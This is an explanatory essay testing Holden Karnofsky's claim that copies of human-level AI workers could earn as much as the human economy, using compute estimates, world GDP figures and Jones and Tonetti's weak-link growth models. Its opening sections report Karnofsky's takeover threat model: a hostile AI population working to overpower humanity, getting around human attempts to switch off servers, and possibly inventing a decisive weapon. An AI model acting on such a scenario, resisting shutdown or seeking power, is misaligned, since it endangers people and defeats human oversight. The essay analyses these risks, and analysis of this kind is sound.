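# Could a Virtual Economy of Human-Level AI Workers Become as Large as the Human Economy?

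## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

In debates about advanced AI, a virtual economy is the income that AI workers earn and the resources they hold, either themselves or through the people and companies that own them. An AI worker is a running copy of an AI system that does one person's work. Software is easy to copy, so a company with one system that can do an office job can have as many of these workers as its computers can run. Some writers expect AI workers to produce more than humans do, while others expect them to remain a modest part of an economy that still depends on people.

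The claim is a single sentence from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. He wrote that very large numbers of AIs, if each could earn far more than the average person, might come to have "a 'virtual economy' at least as big as the human one." The workers he had in mind were scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders, who use mathematical models to trade in financial markets.

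Karnofsky's essay is about whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they worked together to do it. It is not an economic forecast, and it leaves aside whether AI systems would ever want to overpower us. The usual argument for worrying about this assumed superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers", able to design weapons, break into computers and manipulate people far better than any human could. Many readers find that hard to believe, so Karnofsky assumed only a human-level AI, meaning one that has no body but can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He argued that such systems could still rival humanity in numbers and resources, since whoever built the first one could soon run several hundred million copies, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. He made much the same argument in an interview,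 *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), this time describing an AI "population explosion".

Karnofsky compared the AIs to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet. In his comparison, this population is about as large as ours, growing fast, and trying to bring down our civilization, but it can act on Earth only through the internet. He says we should worry about these people, and so we should also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

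The comparison to people on another planet answers the objection that something without hands can't do much, because a skilled person with an internet connection can earn money, hire people and place orders. It is less useful for the economics, because people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, while AI workers use electricity from Earth's grids and run on chips in data centers that somebody on Earth owns. Karnofsky considers the worry that humans could switch the servers off, and thinks a large AI population would probably find a way around that. But the comparison doesn't help estimate what customers on Earth would pay for the hundred-millionth programmer, and his claim about the virtual economy depends on that price.

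### GDP, income and wealth

Value added is what a producer's output sells for, minus what the producer paid for inputs bought from other producers. A bakery that buys $1 of flour and power and sells a $4 loaf has added $3. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the total for a whole economy over a year. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) defines it as the sum of value added by all resident producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. Subtracting inputs keeps economists from counting the flour twice, once at the mill and again in the loaf. Likewise, if a firm sells $100 of AI-written software and spends $30 on electricity and rented chips, its value added is $70, and the $30 is recorded in the accounts of the power company and the chip owner.

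Every dollar of value added becomes somebody's income, as wages, profit, rent, interest or tax. The labor share is the part that goes to human workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. An AI worker is also capital, so national accounts record the income it generates as its owner's. If an AI economy grew at the expense of human jobs, the measured labor share would fall.

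Income is a flow, measured per year, while wealth is a stock, the value of what a person, company or country owns at a given moment, minus debts. The two can move separately. If a trader's shares double in price, the trader is richer, but the gain itself adds nothing to GDP. This distinction matters because the claim relies partly on traders.

GDP also makes an AI economy look better than it is, because the World Bank calculates it without deducting for the wear and aging of equipment. Chips go out of date within years, while a warehouse might last for decades, so an economy made of data centers has to spend more of its GDP on replacing equipment.

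The disagreement depends on the last concept, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities divided by the percentage change in their relative price. If coffee becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to tea, many people switch, and the ratio of coffee to tea might rise by 20 percent. The elasticity is then about 2, which makes the drinks substitutes, and coffee's share of the money spent on the pair rises. People who take milk in their coffee want some of each, so the same fall in price relative to milk might raise the ratio of coffee to milk by only 2 percent. That elasticity is about 0.2, which makes coffee and milk complements, and coffee's share of the spending falls because people pay less for it and buy hardly any more.

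Whether a large supply of AI workers would create a large AI economy depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work. If it is above one, AI work will take a growing share of income as it becomes cheap and plentiful, as coffee might if it could easily replace tea. If it is below one, the two kinds of work are more like coffee and milk, which people use together, and the share of income going to human work will rise even as the quantity of AI work grows.

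### As large in what sense?

"As big as the human one" could mean that AI workers are as numerous as human workers, that they add as much value in a year, or that they (or their owners) control as many resources. Karnofsky moves between these meanings. He writes of AIs out-numbering and out-resourcing humans, and he answers an objection about the balance of power by saying that what matters is the total number and resources on each side. The ambiguity does little harm to his argument, since a hostile population could use any of the three, but anyone checking the claim has to separate them.

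AI workers could outnumber people and still produce less value. On a hypothetical island, 100 people each add $50,000 of value a year, and 200 AI workers, which mostly sort email and draft reports, each add $10,000. The AI workers outnumber the people two to one but add only $2 million a year, compared with the people's $5 million.

Now suppose the number of AI workers doubles to 400 and, because the islanders have only so much email, the value of each AI worker's output drops to $4,000. Total AI value added falls by a fifth, to $1.6 million. The islanders benefit, since they get twice the work for less money, but AI value added doesn't include their gain.

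A population that consumes almost nothing can come to control a large share of resources even if its income is modest. Suppose one company owns all 200 AI workers from the earlier example, who bring in $2 million a year. It spends a quarter of that on replacing worn-out chips and saves the remaining $1.5 million. The people start with $20 million of land, houses and boats, but they have living expenses and save only $250,000 a year. Ignoring interest and the value of the chips, the company's savings match everyone else's wealth after 16 years, even though its yearly output is always less than half of theirs. Whether the AI workers would own any of this wealth, rather than the company's shareholders, is a separate question.

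"The human one" is also ambiguous. It might mean today's human economy, or the human economy as it would be alongside all those AI workers. People with AI assistants might produce far more than they do now, or find fewer buyers for their own work. Today's economy has the advantage that statisticians have already measured it.

### The yardsticks

World GDP in 2025 was $118.35 trillion, according to the World Bank. In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast that it would pass $128 trillion in 2026, with $32.64 trillion of that in the United States, as charted in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Both totals are in current dollars at market exchange rates, so part of the rise reflects higher prices and currency movements.

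The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency, projects that 186 million people will be unemployed in 2026, and UN News (2026) gives the matching unemployment rate as 4.9 percent. These figures imply a labor force of about 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have jobs. An older ILO count, cited by Gresser (2023) in *PPI’s Trade Fact of the Week*, put the labor force at 3.602 billion in 2023, growing by 37 million a year. At that pace it would reach about 3.7 billion in 2026, so the 3.8 billion estimate is probably accurate to within a few percent. Karnofsky instead used the world's working-age population of roughly 5 billion, which includes students, parents at home and anyone else without a job. An AI population could match the number of employed people well before it matched his figure.

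Dividing world GDP by 3.6 billion workers gives about $33,000 each. Few people earn that much, because the figure includes the return on land and equipment and averages over enormous differences. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* reports that 57.9 percent of the world's employment in 2025 was informal, without contracts, protections or reliable pay. UN News reports that nearly 300 million workers live on less than $3 a day. So when Karnofsky supposes that each AI could earn a lot compared with the average human, he is setting a fairly low bar for a software engineer.

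The American average is much higher, at roughly $200,000 per worker, or around six times the world average of $33,000. This estimate divides the forecast US GDP of $32.64 trillion by an assumed workforce of about 160 million. Both averages are in current dollars at market exchange rates, which are the better basis here because AI workers would sell their services and buy their chips across borders at market prices. Wikipedia's *List of countries by GDP (PPP) per person employed*, using World Bank data, gives an American average of $153,725 for 2024, but that figure isn't directly comparable with $33,000. It is in 2021 prices and adjusted for purchasing power parity (PPP), which, as Our World in Data explains, accounts for differences in prices between countries, so a cheap haircut in Delhi counts for more than its dollar price.

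By these figures, the claim about value added is true if the number of AI workers, multiplied by the value each one adds in a year, reaches $118 trillion.

| Value added per AI worker per year | AI workers needed to match 2025 world GDP |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 11.8 billion |
| $33,000 (world average) | 3.6 billion |
| $200,000 (roughly the US average) | 590 million |
| $400,000 | 300 million |

The table makes the claim look easier to meet than it is, for two reasons. One is that an American's $200,000 comes partly from offices, vehicles and machinery. If the labor share were 60 percent, an AI worker that took over the person's job at the same pay would bring in $120,000, and matching world GDP would take nearly a billion of them. The more serious problem is that the value of each AI worker depends on how many there are. Each row holds that value fixed while the number runs into the hundreds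 of millions or billions, but the island's email sorters showed that it can fall when the number doubles. A few thousand extra quantitative traders might each earn a trader's income, but it doesn't follow that 300 million would.

Without AI, the human economy grows slowly. The UN Statistics Division puts growth in output per worker at 1.7 percent for 2025, a rate that would double it in about 41 years. If AI earnings did compound through reinvestment, the human economy would grow little in the meantime. Matching humans' control of resources would be harder than matching their yearly value added, because the world's wealth is several times its GDP and most of it already has owners.

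### Three positions

Karnofsky thinks that skilled remote work pays well enough, and that AI workers could be copied fast enough, for the AIs' combined earnings to rival humanity's.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti represent the main opposing view. They argue that an economy is only as productive as its weak links, the essential tasks that machines still can't do. In their view, income goes to those scarce tasks no matter how many AI workers there are.

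The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky thanks for discussions of the essay, emphasizes physical production. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he describes a world in which robots also take over physical work and growth depends on how quickly the machine economy can copy all its own parts, which might take a few months.

They disagree partly about quantities, such as how many AI workers the world's chips can run, and partly about prices, such as what a scientist, programmer or trader would earn once there were hundreds of millions of them. Karnofsky and the weak-link economists disagree most sharply over how far work done through a screen can replace work done in person, which is the elasticity of substitution again. Shulman answers that robots will do the in-person work too. The question then becomes how fast anyone can build robots,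 chips and power plants, and how quickly AI earnings could pay for them. Ownership is a further question, because the AIs could control nothing in a virtual economy of $118 trillion a year if human shareholders collected everything the AI workers earned.

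## The case that AI workers could out-earn humanity

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. The company that trains the first human-level AI will therefore already have enough computers to run a very large number of copies. Karnofsky gave the arithmetic for the number of copies, but not for how much each would have to earn.

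### Where the 300 million comes from

Engineers count computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In a footnote on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumed that a human-level AI would take about 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. If the company then spent the same amount of computing on running the system, it would get

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds of work.

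A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this comes to 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. That is enough for 300 million copies to each work for a year.

The number of copies that could work at the same time depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies continuously. Doing the same training in three months would take four times as many computers, which could run about 1.2 billion copies.

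Karnofsky adapted both inputs from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a very different world. Nobody knew how to build one, so she used biology, mainly the human brain, as a guide. Her central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s and that the AI would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs might be less efficient than evolution's.

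Training takes so much computing power because AI systems learn by trial and error. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a speech recognition system that guesses what someone said in a recording, sees the right answer, adjusts itself, and repeats this millions of times. Each attempt runs the model again, so training takes as much computing power as a huge amount of ordinary use. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* makes the same point with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Training it on a medium-sized computer that can run it would have taken tens to hundreds of years, so OpenAI used a supercomputer and finished in months.

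In simplified form, Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = FLOP per second of running × seconds of experience.

Karnofsky's 10^16 seconds is the computation used to train the AI divided by the computation needed to run it for one second. It is therefore also the amount of practice the AI needed before it could do the job, about 300 million years. A person can become a useful scientist after about 30 years. If an AI needed only that much practice, the computers that trained it in a year could run only 30 copies, although the company could buy or rent others. So Karnofsky's large starting population depends on AI needing far more practice than people do.

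Cotra was unsure how much experience an AI would need, and most unsure how long it would have to work on a task before it could learn from the result. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her median estimates of training compute ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on that length. At her estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s to run one AI worker, the low end is enough compute for 32 million worker-years and the high end for over 300 trillion.

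Karnofsky wrote that using Cotra's central estimates would only strengthen his point. That is true over most of her range, but her low-end estimates give only a tenth of his 300 million. He also described his 10^14 FLOP/s as a tenth of her central estimate. Her figure for the brain is ten times his, but her figure for the AI is a hundred times his. The 300 million is therefore better as an illustration than as a forecast.

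### What each one would have to earn

World GDP in 2025 was a little over $118 trillion, so 300 million AI workers would each have to add about $394,000 of value a year to match it. With the unrounded 317 million, the figure is $373,000.

The amount each AI worker would have to earn to match world output also rises over time. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $102.7 trillion in 2022, when Karnofsky wrote, or $342,000 per AI worker. It projects $158.4 trillion for 2031, or $528,000 per AI worker. Part of that increase is inflation, which would also raise what AI workers could charge.

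The $394,000 is about 12 times the average output of a human worker worldwide and twice the American average of roughly $200,000. It is more than most people in Karnofsky's three occupations make. American software engineers and research scientists typically earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000. Quantitative traders at the most successful firms can earn $400,000 or more, but there are few of them. If each AI worker produced only as much as the average American worker, matching world GDP would take about 590 million of them, nearly twice Karnofsky's starting population.

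But comparing annual figures is misleading, because the AI workers would work more hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while each of Karnofsky's 300 million copies would run for all 8,760. Together they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees. Each copy would need to earn only about $45 an hour to make the required $394,000 a year.

A programmer earning $130,000 a year makes $65 an hour. If 300 million AI workers could charge that rate around the clock, they would bring in about $171 trillion a year, well above world GDP. Karnofsky's claim could therefore hold even if AI workers were not geniuses and earned less per hour than a good American programmer, but customers would have to pay for 2.6 trillion hours of such work every year.

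A company could also copy its best AI worker instantly, whereas it takes decades to raise and educate a scientist. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* imagines a company like Google in which every employee is a copy of whoever is best at that job, and the copies can share everything they learn. The company would save on recruitment and training, and could move millions of workers from one occupation to another when prices changed. But copying would also reduce what the people selling the work could charge for it. Top traders and scientists earn a lot partly because few people can do what they do, and copying would remove that scarcity.

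AI workers might also think much faster than people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the leading AI company Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. But a copy that thinks 60 times as fast needs roughly 60 times the computing power, so we can't multiply Karnofsky's 300 million by this speed. Five million such copies would do about as much thinking as 300 million at human speed.

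Speed is still valuable when one step has to follow another. A project that takes a mathematician five years might take a fast AI worker a month. Speed would help much less with a clinical trial, because the patients would not recover any faster. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world or of other software may limit fast AI workers.

### More computers and better programs

Karnofsky expects the population to grow from several hundred million copies to billions as the AIs earn money to buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.

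The hardware argument depends on AI workers earning more than they cost to run. 80,000 Hours estimates that running an AI chip costs about $2 an hour, and suggests that a chip able to do a knowledge worker's job could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Karnofsky's claim requires $45 an hour, which is within that range and would leave $43 an hour for buying more chips.

Human workers no longer multiply like this, but in his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky says that for most of history they did, though slowly. More people had more ideas, which produced more resources, which fed more people, so economic growth sped up over the centuries. A couple of hundred years ago, people stopped turning extra resources into extra children, and growth has been roughly steady since. With AI, he says, you can turn resources into workers "in this very simple linear way", and the loop could start again.

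He also cites a report for Open Philanthropy in which David Roodman extrapolated the long history of accelerating growth and got an infinitely large economy sometime this century. That can't happen, so the trend would have to break, but the extrapolation shows how fast growth could become if extra output again produced extra workers.

Some evidence suggests that the hardware loop already works. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies have been multiplying their computing power by three to four each year and their revenue by four to five. Revenue per unit of computing has therefore risen even as the companies sell much more AI. This may not last as AI spreads, because 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a footnote that AI is still a small part of the economy and has many untapped uses. How quickly companies could turn earnings into new AI workers also depends on how fast factories can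 make chips.

AI research could increase the population of AI workers without any new chips. If researchers find a way to run the same AI with half the computing power, a company can run twice as many copies. In Karnofsky's scenario, the researchers are AIs themselves, so the company would then have twice as many researchers, who might double the efficiency again.

Whether this continues depends on how much the extra researchers achieve. Suppose efficiency doubles once, and after that every doubling in the number of researchers raises efficiency by only 41 percent, so that doubling efficiency takes four times as many researchers. The first doubling then leads to gains of 41 percent, 19 percent, 9 percent and so on, and the population levels off at four times its original size. If every doubling of researchers instead doubled efficiency, the population would keep growing until it ran into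 some other limit. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the returns to research are high enough for this, but the estimates it relies on are also consistent with lower returns.

The article says that the number of AI models a given set of chips can run has been more than tripling each year. Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, estimated that AI researchers would most likely fit three years of progress into one. Three years of tripling is a 27-fold increase, so 10 million AI workers, for example, would become 270 million in a year. However, the threefold rate comes from studies of how efficiently companies train models, and 80,000 Hours assumes that the efficiency of running them improves at a similar pace.

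Applied to Karnofsky's 300 million, the same increase would give 8.1 billion AI workers, more than twice the number of people with jobs. The more AI workers there are, the less each has to earn:

| AI workers running all year | Value each must add in a year | Per hour of running |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million (low end of Cotra's medians) | $3.7 million | $422 |
| 300 million (Karnofsky) | $394,000 | $45 |
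| 1 billion | $118,000 | $13.50 |
| 8.1 billion (Karnofsky's number after a 27-fold gain) | $14,600 | $1.67 |

If 8.1 billion AI workers each earned $1.67 an hour, far less than any American programmer charges today, together they would out-earn today's humans. This low threshold is the best reason to take the claim seriously, because even after a large fall in pay, the AIs' total income would still be higher as long as their numbers grew enough to make up for it.

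### How Karnofsky's view developed

Karnofsky has since put less weight on earnings. In the 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said that real-world experiments and construction would hold back some kinds of progress. He thought other kinds would be only somewhat limited, because automated factories could build things like solar panels, which would supply the energy and money to build more. This goes beyond the 2022 argument about remote workers, because construction requires physical work.

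By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. His wife is one of the company's founders, so he has a large financial stake in AI succeeding. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that if humans and AIs came into conflict, humans would start with "the vast share of the resources". He thought the AIs' most likely way to overcome this was research and development, because better technology can let a small force beat a much larger one. He didn't withdraw the claim about the virtual economy, but his worry no longer depends on it, because AIs could invent a decisive weapon without having earned much money.

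Karnofsky also imagined an AI company with a few dozen top researchers suddenly getting a million copies of them. He used a million only as an example, noting that the number would depend on how much computing the company used for each AI. He finds it hard to believe that the copies would achieve little, given how much AI companies pay for a single top researcher. Some people expect this because the copies would have to share the same chips for their experiments, but he thinks the company would reorganize its work around having plenty of talent and too few chips.

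Still, he gave only even odds that AIs as good as human AI researchers would produce several years' worth of progress within six to twelve months. The growth from 300 million AI workers to 8.1 billion assumes progress about that fast.

In the same interview, Karnofsky said that extra minds are worth much more in some fields than in others. He thinks a million more scientists would speed up a science a great deal, but he doubts that a million more persuasion experts would change many votes, since political campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion and find only small effects. Even in science, he said, each researcher discovers less as a field matures, because people make the easy discoveries first. He expects the increase in AI researchers to be large enough to outweigh this. Even if he is right about total progress, the 300-millionth AI scientist would probably add less than the first.

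### What has to be true

The case for a virtual economy as large as the human one has three premises that need evidence.

AI workers could out-earn humanity only if there were enough of them. Karnofsky based his number on a guess about how much computing a brain does, made before anyone had built AI systems that could do office work. Estimates can now start from actual chips and models. The research group Epoch AI used this approach to estimate that OpenAI could run about seven million AI workers in 2025, a figure that 80,000 Hours cites. The number also depends on how much computing each task takes. If an AI needs to think for a hundred times as long to match an expert, the same chips can do only a hundredth as much expert work.

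Pay also has to stay high as the number of AI workers grows. The calculation at $65 an hour assumes that the 300-millionth AI programmer can charge as much as a human programmer does now, which seems unlikely. 80,000 Hours estimates that there are only about 10 million scientists in the world, so if all 300 million AI workers became scientists, they would outnumber human scientists by 30 to one.

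But Karnofsky's claim can hold even if pay falls, because total income still rises as long as pay falls by less than half each time the number of workers doubles. Epoch AI's GATE model, for example, simulates how companies might reinvest AI earnings in hardware. 80,000 Hours reports that with the model's default settings, there are 500 billion AI workers after 15 years and world GDP is 30 times larger. Even if AI workers produced all of that output, it would come to only about $7,000 each, less than a quarter of what the average human worker produces now.

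Finally, there has to be demand for what AI workers produce. 80,000 Hours argues for explosive growth, but it says that growth would fizzle out if AI workers never got robots. Everyone might already have the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision, and an extra chip would then earn less than it cost to make. 80,000 Hours also argues that people could keep spending as AI takes jobs. It expects wages to rise at first in the jobs that AI can't do, many of them manual, and people could also spend savings and welfare payments.

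That may show that people would have money, but they wouldn't necessarily spend it on work AIs can do through a screen. Someone whose income doubles might want a bigger house or more help caring for a parent. AIs can design the house and schedule the carers' visits, but without robots, people still have to build the house and care for the parent.

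## The case that unautomated work keeps the AI economy small

Building the house and caring for the parent are both weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which such tasks limit the whole. If machines became infinitely good at a third of all work, the country would be only about a fifth richer. The income would go to whoever did the other two-thirds.

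*growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) explains that the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger helped inspire an early version of this idea. A rubber seal called an O-ring turned brittle in the cold and leaked, and the shuttle exploded. Better engines would not have saved it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a similar point about computers. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

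### How the model works

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a fixed list of tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil and plant the seed, for example, though they once tilled by hand, then with an ox, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Total output depends on how much of each task gets done:

Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^r + α₂Y₂^r + α₃Y₃^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task. The α's weight each task by its importance. Z stands for improvements that don't belong to any one task, such as better quality. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3.

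Because σ is below one, r is negative. Doing an enormous amount of one task therefore shrinks its term in the brackets to almost nothing, and output stops rising. Doing very little of a task makes its term huge, which pushes total output toward zero.

Machines or people can do each task:

Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ.

Here Kᵢ is the amount of capital (machines and software, including AI workers) that firms assign to task i, Lᵢ is the number of human workers they assign to it, and aᵢ and bᵢ are how much of the task one unit of capital and one worker get done, respectively. The plus sign means a firm can use either machines or people for a task, and will choose whichever is cheaper. For example, a tractor can replace a farmhand at tilling, but more tilling can't make up for a lack of planting.

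A plane trip works in much the same way. Suppose it takes 100 minutes, with 33 in the air and 67 spent getting to and through airports. Even if the flight took no time, the trip would still take 67 minutes, so you could make only one and a half times as many trips. The model gives the same answer when σ is one half.

### Infinitely good software

Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some group of tasks and nothing else changes. The sum in the brackets has two parts, A for that group and H for all other tasks. In a competitive market, each part's fraction of the sum equals its share of total spending, so if people spend a share s of their money on the AI tasks, H is 1 − s of the sum.

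Once AI can do unlimited amounts of its tasks, A falls to zero and only H is left. Raising what remains to the power 1/r gives the gain:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

When σ is one half, the exponent is −1 and the gain is 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely good software would multiply output by 1/0.98, or raise it by about 2 percent.

A human-level AI could do far more than write software. Labor receives about two-thirds of US GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. That makes s one-third. Output would then rise by 50 percent if σ is one half, or by about 19 percent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. They also consider a distant future in which people still do 5 percent of tasks and machines are infinitely good at the other 95 percent.

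| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labor (33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The gains depend heavily on σ. If σ were one or more, they would be infinite in every row, because people could replace scarce tasks with plentiful ones. Jones's later journal article seems to use an even lower value. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from it in which half of all economic inputs are taken over by AI and GDP rises by only 19 percent, which is what the formula gives if σ is 0.2.

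The formula also understates the gain, because it leaves the office workers idle after AI replaces them. If they all moved into the remaining occupations and did them as well as the people already there, the workforce in those occupations would double. Under the same production function, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19, which is still well short of doubling the economy.

### What AI workers would earn

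Karnofsky's claim depends on how much of this output AI workers would be paid for. If σ is below one, AI work and unautomated work are complements, like coffee and milk, and AI work's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper.

The ratio of spending on AI work to spending on everything else is proportional to AI's relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. Suppose AI work starts at 30 percent of spending, a ratio of 30 to 70, and its relative price falls 100-fold. If σ is 0.5, buyers use ten times as much AI work relative to everything else, but at a hundredth of the relative price. The ratio therefore falls by a factor of ten, to 3 to 70, and AI's share of spending drops to about 4 percent.

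| σ | Relative quantity of AI work after the price falls 100-fold | AI share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times as much | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 4% |
| 1 | 100 times | 30% |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 98% |

This counts against the argument that growing numbers of AI workers could make up for falling pay, which works only if σ is above one. Doubling the amount of AI work relative to everything else cuts its relative price to a quarter if σ is 0.5, and to a tenth if σ is 0.3.

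These results assume that sellers of AI work compete. A company that controlled all the AI workers could run fewer of them and charge almost as much as people do now. Even so, if it took over all cognitive labor at current wages, it would collect about a third of GDP, half as much as everyone else combined.

### Seventy years of automation

The main evidence for a low σ comes from studies of how readily firms replace workers with earlier kinds of machines. The studies Jones and Tonetti cite mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower still, because those studies include cases where a firm automates a new task. None of these studies measures how well remote work can replace in-person work, which matters more for Karnofsky's claim.

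Computers offer a more direct comparison with AI. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, so computing has become far cheaper and more plentiful. Yet the share of US private business income going to owners of computers has stayed within a narrow range, as expected if σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti report that it rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

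But that share was zero before computers existed, so it must have grown as they took over their first tasks. The record suggests that income from computers rose more because they took on new kinds of work than because they got better at the old kinds. AI workers might be able to take over many more kinds of work.

Jones and Tonetti's study of American growth since 1950 points the same way. They look at total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that remains after accounting for extra workers and machines. In private business it grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. To explain this, they divide it as follows:

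productivity growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people).

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the contribution of general improvement, which includes people getting better at individual tasks, was zero or slightly negative. They suspect that today's college graduates are not much better at writing essays without a computer than graduates were in 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Capital received about 35 percent of income over the period, and 35 percent of 3.6 is about 1.3, which is enough to account for all of the growth.

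They then imagine that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth would have disappeared. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42 percent, as ever-better machines competed to do the same few tasks.

In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti call their measure of automation the key "weak link" in their results. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the data would hardly show that automation drove growth.

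### Taking over more kinds of work

A low σ limits how much AI workers can earn from a fixed set of tasks, but they can still earn more by taking over new ones. If all tasks are equally important, and AI and people do all the work between them, then

AI income ÷ human income = β/(1 − β) × (relative price of AI work)^(1−σ),

where β is the fraction of tasks that AI does. Suppose again that σ is 0.5 and that AI does its tasks at a hundredth of the human price. If it does 30 percent of tasks, it earns about 4 percent of income. At 81 percent of tasks, it earns 30 percent. It matches human income when it does about 91 percent of tasks, and at 99 percent it earns ten times as much as people do. If σ is 0.3, AI has to do about 96 percent of tasks to match human income.

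This is a much harder condition than Karnofsky had in mind, because his AI workers could do only what people can do remotely. But weak links don't rule out a large AI economy, because AI's income could keep growing as long as AI took over new tasks quickly enough to make up for falling prices on the old ones.

For machines in general, these two forces have roughly balanced. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automated fraction of tasks in American business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose from 35 percent to 42 percent. So machines took over most of the tasks that people did in 1950, and people still received more than half of income.

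In the model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the machine's owner at first earns about what the worker did. If AI learned to do a nurse's job at a nurse's wage, it would initially bring in a nurse's income. As AI nurses became cheaper, that income would shrink, and their owners would have to find other jobs for them.

### Two simulations

To estimate how fast this might go, Jones and Tonetti simulate their model year by year. Each year, the economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines much faster than they improve people. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and provides more money for research. Karnofsky described the same kind of loop, but in this model weak links slow it down.

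In the slower of the model's two simulations, AI continues the trend in American business since 1950, and growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

In the faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Since infinite income is impossible, this means that growth becomes too fast for the model to remain useful.

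Each simulation has three versions, which differ in what happens to the last few tasks:

| What happens to the last tasks | Share of income that eventually goes to capital |
|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | Falls to zero |
| People's fraction of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | About 37% |
| Machines eventually do everything | 100% |

In the long run, either none or all of income could go to AI workers and other machines, depending on a few percent of tasks. In the slower simulation, the three versions look almost the same for 75 years, so people could not tell from economic growth which one they were in. Machines receive more than half of income in the long run only under full automation. In the middle version, growth can speed up enormously while people still receive most of the income.

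These numbers are rough and keep changing. In the January draft, output is 19 percent above its old trend by 2060, compared with 13 percent in the March draft, which is used here for the model and both simulations. In slides from May, Jones showed faster growth in both simulations, with growth in the faster one reaching 13 percent a year while still rising. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version of the paper in November.

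The faster simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the historical average, but AI has not yet had an effect that large. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found only small effects on national productivity so far. It also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so weak links may not be the reason the effects are small.

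### How soon could AI do the remaining work?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) thinks that the model explains past growth reasonably well but that little in it is specific to AI. He was responding to the January draft, which put output only 4 percent above trend by 2040. The faster simulation partly addresses his criticism, but several of his objections also apply to it.

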